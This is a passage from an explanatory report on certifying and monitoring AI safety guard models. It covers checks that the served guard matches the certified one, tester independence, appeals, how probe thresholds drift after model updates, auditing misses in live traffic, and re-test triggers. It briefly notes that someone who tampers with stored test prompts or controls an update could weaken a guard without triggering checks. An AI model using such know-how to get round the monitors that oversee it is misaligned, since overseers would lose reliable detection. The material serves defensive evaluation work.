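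Guards should be easier to check than chatbots because they give short answers. If the service returns scores, a tester with a trusted copy of the weights can send the same messages to both and compare the scores. If it returns only verdicts, the tester needs enough messages to find a disagreement. For example, if a substitute model disagrees with the certified one on 2% of messages, a test with 150 random messages has a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

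The tester needs fewer messages if their scores are close to the threshold, because a small change in the model can flip those verdicts. If the certified guard and the model being tested disagree on 20% of such messages, 14 messages give about a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. Batching can also flip a close verdict, however, so a single disagreement proves little. The tester first has to measure how often the certified guard disagrees with itself on these messages, then compare that rate with how often the two models disagree.

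The tester should send these messages from an ordinary customer account and at varying times. Otherwise the provider could recognise the check and give only the tester the certified model. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the tester could record the guard's scores during the controlled run for later comparison. A service that runs in secure hardware could attest to its weights with every answer, but this would require more complicated infrastructure.

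### Who pays the tester

In most voluntary schemes, the developer would pay for its own certificate. The tester then has a financial reason to please the developer, who can take its next guard model to another tester. A developer could also approach several testers and publish only the best result. Fixed rules for outcomes limit this, but the tester still makes many choices that affect the counts, including which items to write and how to settle disputed labels.

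Large deployers could share the cost of testing, but they might want to keep the results to themselves. A government could pay, but its budget would limit how many guards it could test. Developers could also pay a fixed fee into a common fund that assigns testers at random. This seems the best option if enough testers exist, because the industry still pays but developers can't choose their testers. Whatever the arrangement, the certificate should state who paid and whether any payment depended on the outcome.

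A tester can have conflicts of interest even if the developer doesn't pay it. Google told Ofcom that any outside accreditor should have to show that it neither develops detection technology nor has links to companies that do. Ukie wanted a transparent selection process, and the NCA wanted checks for conflicts of interest and a way to keep multiple accreditors consistent. Ofcom agreed that these factors were relevant, but as of May 2026 it hadn't decided whether to appoint an outside body.

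Strict independence can be hard to achieve when test material is rare. The Internet Watch Foundation has the datasets and legal standing to help with tests on abuse images, and has offered to do so. However, its members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it supplies the industry with hashes of known images. A tool that uses those hashes could do very well on test images from the same collection. This doesn't imply that the charity would be unfair, and excluding it might leave nobody able to run the test. It would be sensible for the charity to hold the images and run the software, while a separate body chose the sample and calculated the results.

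Confidentiality is another concern. Google warned that an outside accreditor would learn how platforms keep their users safe, and that leaks could expose trade secrets or help people evade detection. A guard model's tester would hold the restricted annex, so the tester needs security at least as good as the developer's and a contract forbidding any other use of the material.

### Appeals

Testers make mistakes, so a developer needs a way to challenge a result. The feasibility study left open whether the UK scheme should allow appeals and whether they should come after the audit, after testing or only after the final decision. It recommended looking at existing schemes such as Cyber Essentials, the UK's certification for basic computer security.

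For a guard certificate, three grounds for appeal seem reasonable: the tester ran the wrong configuration, applied the plan incorrectly or used wrong labels. The first two are fairly easy to settle from the hashes and the log. Disputes over labels are harder, because a successful appeal over a few items can change the outcome. If ExampleGuard's developer persuaded the tester to remove 4 of the 14 missed hate items as mislabelled, the guard would have 10 misses in 396 items and would pass.

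Even if the developer is right about all four, it has no reason to challenge wrong labels that helped its guard, such as harmful messages labelled benign that the guard passed. When a developer appeals, people who don't know the guard's verdicts should therefore review a random sample of all the items as well as the disputed ones. If the sample suggests that labelling errors are common, the tester should have the whole category relabelled before recalculating the result.

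An appeal also exposes hidden items, because the developer can't dispute a label without knowing what the message says. Once the developer knows, the item is useless for testing its next version. The tester could let an independent expert argue the developer's case without passing on the text, or show the disputed items to the developer and then retire them. The second option is fairer to the developer, and a limit on the number of disputed items would reduce how many are lost. The original certificate should stay in the public log with a note of the appeal and its outcome, so that readers can see what changed and why.

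## When a certificate stops being valid

A certificate's figures remain a correct record of the test, but a deployer uses them to predict how the guard will behave later. That prediction can fail if the guard, the main model, the policy or the traffic changes, and each change affects different lines of the certificate.

### What each change invalidates

If the developer retrains the guard, its miss rates, false-alarm rates and calibration figures are no longer valid. The tester can reuse the test items if the developer hasn't seen them, so the new test mostly takes computing time. Changing the threshold invalidates only the miss and false-alarm rates, because the scores and their calibration stay the same. Changing another entry in the configuration record, such as numerical precision or serving software, might alter almost no verdicts or a great many, so the tester has to rerun the guard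 to find out.

Replacing the main model doesn't invalidate any figures for a guard that reads only users' prompts, because the guard gives a prompt the same score whichever chatbot answers it. For a guard that reads responses, the replacement invalidates the response figures, because the new model writes different answers and the tester needs labelled examples of them. It invalidates every figure for a probe such as SingProbe, which reads the main model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text).

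A new policy can change the correct labels even if the guard's verdicts stay the same. ExampleGuard missed none of its 60 self-harm items. Suppose a deployer extends that category to cover advice on extreme fasting, and 20 of the 200 near-misses now count as harmful. If the guard had marked 15 of those 20 as safe, its miss rate rises from 0% to 15 in 80, or 19%. The tester has to relabel the affected items. If the guard reads the policy text at run time, the tester also has to rerun all the categories.

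If only the prevalence in the traffic changes, both error rates still hold, but precision and the corrected probabilities don't. For the guard with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, halving the prevalence from 0.5% to 0.25% lowers precision from 18% to 10%. If people start to write differently, with new slang or a new jailbreak method, the miss rate may no longer hold either, because future messages no longer resemble the test items. When this happens gradually, it is called drift. Measuring its effect requires newly collected and labelled items, so it is the most expensive change to test for.

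### A frozen threshold on an updated model

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens to a probe when the model under it changes. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cells.

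The first nine cells mostly covered the step from a raw language model to its chat version, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine covered updates to models that had usually already had some chat training. Of these, the rate at least doubled in two cells and fell by more than half in one.

The false-alarm rate rose most for the chat version of Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the 995,000 benign messages in the earlier example, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Yet the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more than that.

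A model update can also make a probe too lenient. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's miss rate rose from 26% to 63%, while its AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. A deployer monitoring only AUROC could not have told whether the probe had become too lenient or too strict.

Most deployers replace one chat model with another, so the second group's results are probably closer to what they would see. But Shire and Kim also fed prompts to the models differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not fully explain the gap between them. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

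### Why the ranking survives

Suppose a probe flags everything that scores 50 or more, and an update then moves every score by the same amount:

| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | Result at a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20, 25, 30, 40 | 60, 70, 80 | No errors |
| All scores rise by 15 | 35, 40, 45, 55 | 75, 85, 95 | One false alarm |
| All scores fall by 15 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 45, 55, 65 | One miss |

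In every row, every harmful item scores above every benign one, so AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the error rates depend on where the scores lie relative to 50.

A low false-alarm rate is very sensitive to such a shift. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 9%, and if the spread also grows by a fifth, the rate exceeds 13%. For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim examined 63 cells, which included several layers of each model. The changes in average and spread together accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the cells, while the change in average alone did so in 73%.

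The earlier study *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used AUROC to judge four kinds of probe on two models. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, while quantisation did so in only 1–3%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning is the riskier change, and Duan recommends rechecking probes after it by default. But Duan didn't report false-alarm rates at a frozen threshold, so a deployer can't conclude that quantisation leaves them unchanged. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells needed attention.

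### Checking and repairing the threshold

The easiest check needs no new labels. The deployer keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and compares the new scores with the old. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of those scores, and flagged a problem if the estimate had doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer from the first group, this check caught about 92% of the damaged combinations and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of the damaged combinations.

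Counting how many stored prompts the probe now flags did about as well, catching 94% and clearing 89%. Counting is easier to explain in a certificate and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the deployer can set a new threshold on the same stored prompts. In the first nine cells, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on only about ten high-scoring prompts. By chance alone, the true rate after any one reset could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. A larger set of prompts would narrow that range.

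Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old miss rate. On one dataset, the probe on Mistral-7B caught 71% of harmful prompts before the update and 63% after the reset. A deployer therefore also needs labelled harmful items to measure the miss rate. Certifying the new threshold requires benign items that weren't used to choose it.

Two other repairs can leave the error rates wrong. Duan repaired probes by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old model's, which restored much of the lost AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried this, one version of the map left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. They also tried choosing the threshold on live traffic so that the probe flagged the same share of prompts as before. This works while the harmful share of traffic is steady, but when that share rose from 1% to 5%, keeping the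 flagged share constant forced the threshold up, and the probe caught only 20–32% of harmful prompts.

In attack experiments, someone who could tamper with the stored prompts or control the update could weaken the guard, sometimes without triggering the checks.

### How far this applies to guards that read text

Duan notes that guards that read text are easier to reuse across models than probes are. The frozen-probe results therefore don't imply that an ordinary input guard fails when the chatbot behind it changes. An output guard is more likely to be affected by such a change, since Llama Guard 2's calibration differs widely between chatbots, which suggests that its reliability depends on the chatbot.

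An update to the text guard itself is the closer parallel. A guard built on an LLM also computes its score from internal activations, so retraining could shift all its scores while leaving their order almost unchanged. Shire and Kim didn't test this. They left out successive releases of Llama Guard because the hazard categories had changed along with the model, which would have mixed two effects. They do cite Berlin, who works on security detectors and recalibrates the false-alarm rate at every release because retraining changes the scores. The size of the effect in content-safety guards is unknown, but checking for it takes one run of the stored items, so there is little reason to assume it is absent.

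### Monitoring a certified guard

A deployer can watch for all four kinds of change with three sets of messages. This procedure is a proposal, but each part of it is already common practice somewhere.

1. **A stored benign set** measures false alarms. It contains ordinary messages and near-misses for each category, with the certified guard's score and verdict for each one.
2. **A labelled harmful set** measures misses in each category.
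3. **Audited samples of live traffic**, which people label every month, show whether the messages themselves have changed.

The deployer runs the two stored sets after every known change. If the guard is a hosted service, the deployer should also run them weekly, because the provider may change the model without notice.

The benign set needs near-misses, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, because ordinary messages alone can fail to reveal a problem. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by only 17% on the main benign set. Shire and Kim found that it more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which are near-misses.

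The harmful set has to be large enough in each category to reveal a real decline. With 400 weapons items, the certificate allows 10 misses. If the true miss rate rose from 2% to 4%, the guard would exceed that limit more than 90% of the time. With 60 self-harm items, the same rise would add about one miss, too few to distinguish from chance. Pooling the categories wouldn't help, since they can decline at different speeds. In Duan's tests, probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate safe prompts from unsafe lookalikes.

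Comparing the guard's results on the stored sets with the live audits helps locate a problem. If the guard's verdicts on the stored items have changed, the guard or the model it reads has changed. If the verdicts are the same but the audits show more misses, the traffic has changed, and reinstalling the old version won't help.

### Finding misses in live traffic

Auditing flagged messages is easy. If people label a random sample of 500, the share they label harmful estimates the guard's precision, and multiplying that share by the total number of flagged messages estimates how many harmful messages the guard caught.

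Misses are much harder to find because they are spread thinly through the unflagged messages. In the earlier example of a million messages, with a prevalence of 0.5%, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the guard misses 250 of the 5,000 harmful messages and leaves 975,350 messages unflagged in total. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain two or three misses on average.

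Suppose the reviewers find three harmful messages that the guard missed. Even if the deployer knows exactly how many harmful messages the guard caught, the true miss rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 14%, with each bound at 95% confidence. If the miss rate doubled to 10%, the expected number of misses in the sample would rise only to five, and about one sample in nine would still contain two or fewer. Even after paying for 10,000 labels, the deployer could easily overlook the doubling.

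The remedy is to sample messages with higher scores more heavily, because a missed message often scores just below the threshold. The deployer then weights the labelled messages as in the certificate's own traffic sample. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the deployer splits the same 10,000 labels between two groups:

| Guard's score | Unflagged messages | Misses among them | Labelled | Misses expected in the sample | Weight |
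|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 25,350 | 240 | 5,000 | 47 | 5.07 |
| Below 0.10 | 950,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 190 |

The reviewers now see about 47 misses instead of two or three, so they have more examples of what the guard gets wrong. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 155 to about 53.

The gain depends on few of the missed messages having very low scores. If 50 of the 250 misses scored below 0.10, the standard error would be about 100. The deployer also can't rule out a large number of misses in the low-scoring group. Finding none in a sample of 5,000 of those messages is still compatible with about 570 among all 950,000, more than twice the true total. A score-weighted audit therefore works well for tracking changes from month to month but poorly for proving a low miss rate.

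A second model's score can help find harmful messages that the certified guard confidently scored as safe. If a guard from a different family rates a message as dangerous and the certified guard gave it 0.01, the message should have a high chance of selection. Using a second model's score is also the best approach when the certified guard gives only labels, or puts nearly all its scores at zero or one. Under any sampling rule, every message needs some chance of selection, or the audit will never find the harms that both models overlook.

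### Fixed dates or re-testing after events

A fixed expiry date is simple and covers slow drift that no single event reveals, but a guard can change the day after its test. In the feasibility study for Ofcom, the consultancy PUBLIC discussed a proposed four-year accreditation cycle for the UK scheme. It said Ofcom would need to consider how quickly tools develop and whether their performance might decline. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) require developers to monitor and report any decline, but give no period of validity.

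Four years seems far too long for a certificate of a guard's error rates to stay valid, although it may suit an audit of how a company develops and documents its technology. As evidence of consistent performance, Ofcom itself suggests records covering more than six months and comparisons across updates.

PUBLIC's study also raised the possibility of event-based triggers for re-accreditation. Accreditation could apply to one version of a technology, and a significantly updated version would need accrediting again before Ofcom could require its use. The original version would stay accredited until the end of its accreditation period. This is fair to a service that has already installed the old version, but that version might become worse at catching new kinds of content.

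The study did not define a "significant" update. The safety-technology company Cyacomb asked what would count as one in Ofcom's consultation. In its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026), Ofcom put off deciding how software updates affect re-accreditation until it sets up the scheme. The answer affects safety, because if every small change requires a costly test, developers will delay useful fixes or save them for one large release. The National Crime Agency also worried that accredited software could become obsolete if online services update their systems faster than the developer can update the software.

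For guards, measured effects could settle in most cases whether an update is significant. The tester runs the stored sets through the certified version several times, to learn how many verdicts change by chance, and then through the updated one. If repeat runs change about 3 verdicts in 5,000, an update that changes 4 is insignificant, and one that changes 90 is significant. This is true even if 45 benign messages are newly flagged and 45 others are newly passed, because different users would have their messages blocked although the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

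This rule needs two safeguards. The tester should compare each update with the certified version, not the previous update, because ten updates that each raise the miss rate by 0.3 points raise it by 3 points in total. Retraining should always count as significant, since it can change a guard's behaviour on messages that the stored sets don't contain.

A guard's certificate needs both an expiry date and a list of triggers that end it early. ExampleGuard's six-month term is a judgement, but a deployer can adjust it using the audits. The upper bound on the miss rate for weapons was 4.2% and the limit was 5%, which leaves a margin of 0.8 percentage points. If audits suggest that the miss rate is rising by 0.2 points a month, that margin lasts four months.

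### A proposed trigger table

No existing scheme uses the following rules. They are a proposal, based on the evidence above where there is any.

| Event | What lapses | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or fine-tunes the guard | All figures | Runs a full new test |
| Numerical precision, serving software or the prompt template changes | All figures, until checked | Runs the stored sets; full test if more verdicts change than in repeat runs |
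| The deployer moves the threshold | Error rates | Measures both rates at the new threshold on items that didn't help to choose it |
| A new main model, with a probe as guard | All figures | Runs the stored sets before launch, resets the threshold if necessary, then runs a full test |
| A new main model, with a guard that reads responses | Response figures | Labels a sample of the new model's responses and tests on it |
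| A new main model, with a guard that reads only prompts | Nothing | Confirms that the guard's configuration is unchanged |
| The policy forbids or allows something new | The affected categories, or all of them if the guard reads the policy | Relabels the affected items and recalculates or reruns |
| The product adds a language or a new group of users | Nothing for existing users, but the new ones are out of scope | Tests on items from the new traffic |
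| Prevalence changes | Precision and corrected probabilities | Recalculates them with the new prevalence |
| Verdicts on stored items change without a known cause | All figures | Asks the provider what changed, then runs a full test |
| An audit puts a category's miss rate above its limit | That category | Adds recent items and tests the category again |
| The expiry date passes | All figures | Runs a full test with some new items |

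The stored sets are for deciding when to test again. A new certificate needs items that the developer hasn't seen.

Emergency fixes need an exception. When a new jailbreak is spreading, a deployer shouldn't have to keep a weak guard in place for weeks because it is the certified one. The developer could release the fix at once, the tester could mark the certificate as "suspended" in the public log, and the deployer could run the stored sets the same day. The deployer needs that quick run because a hurried fix may reduce misses by flagging far more content of every kind, including harmless content. If the full test isn't finished within, say, 30 days, the suspension would become a withdrawal.
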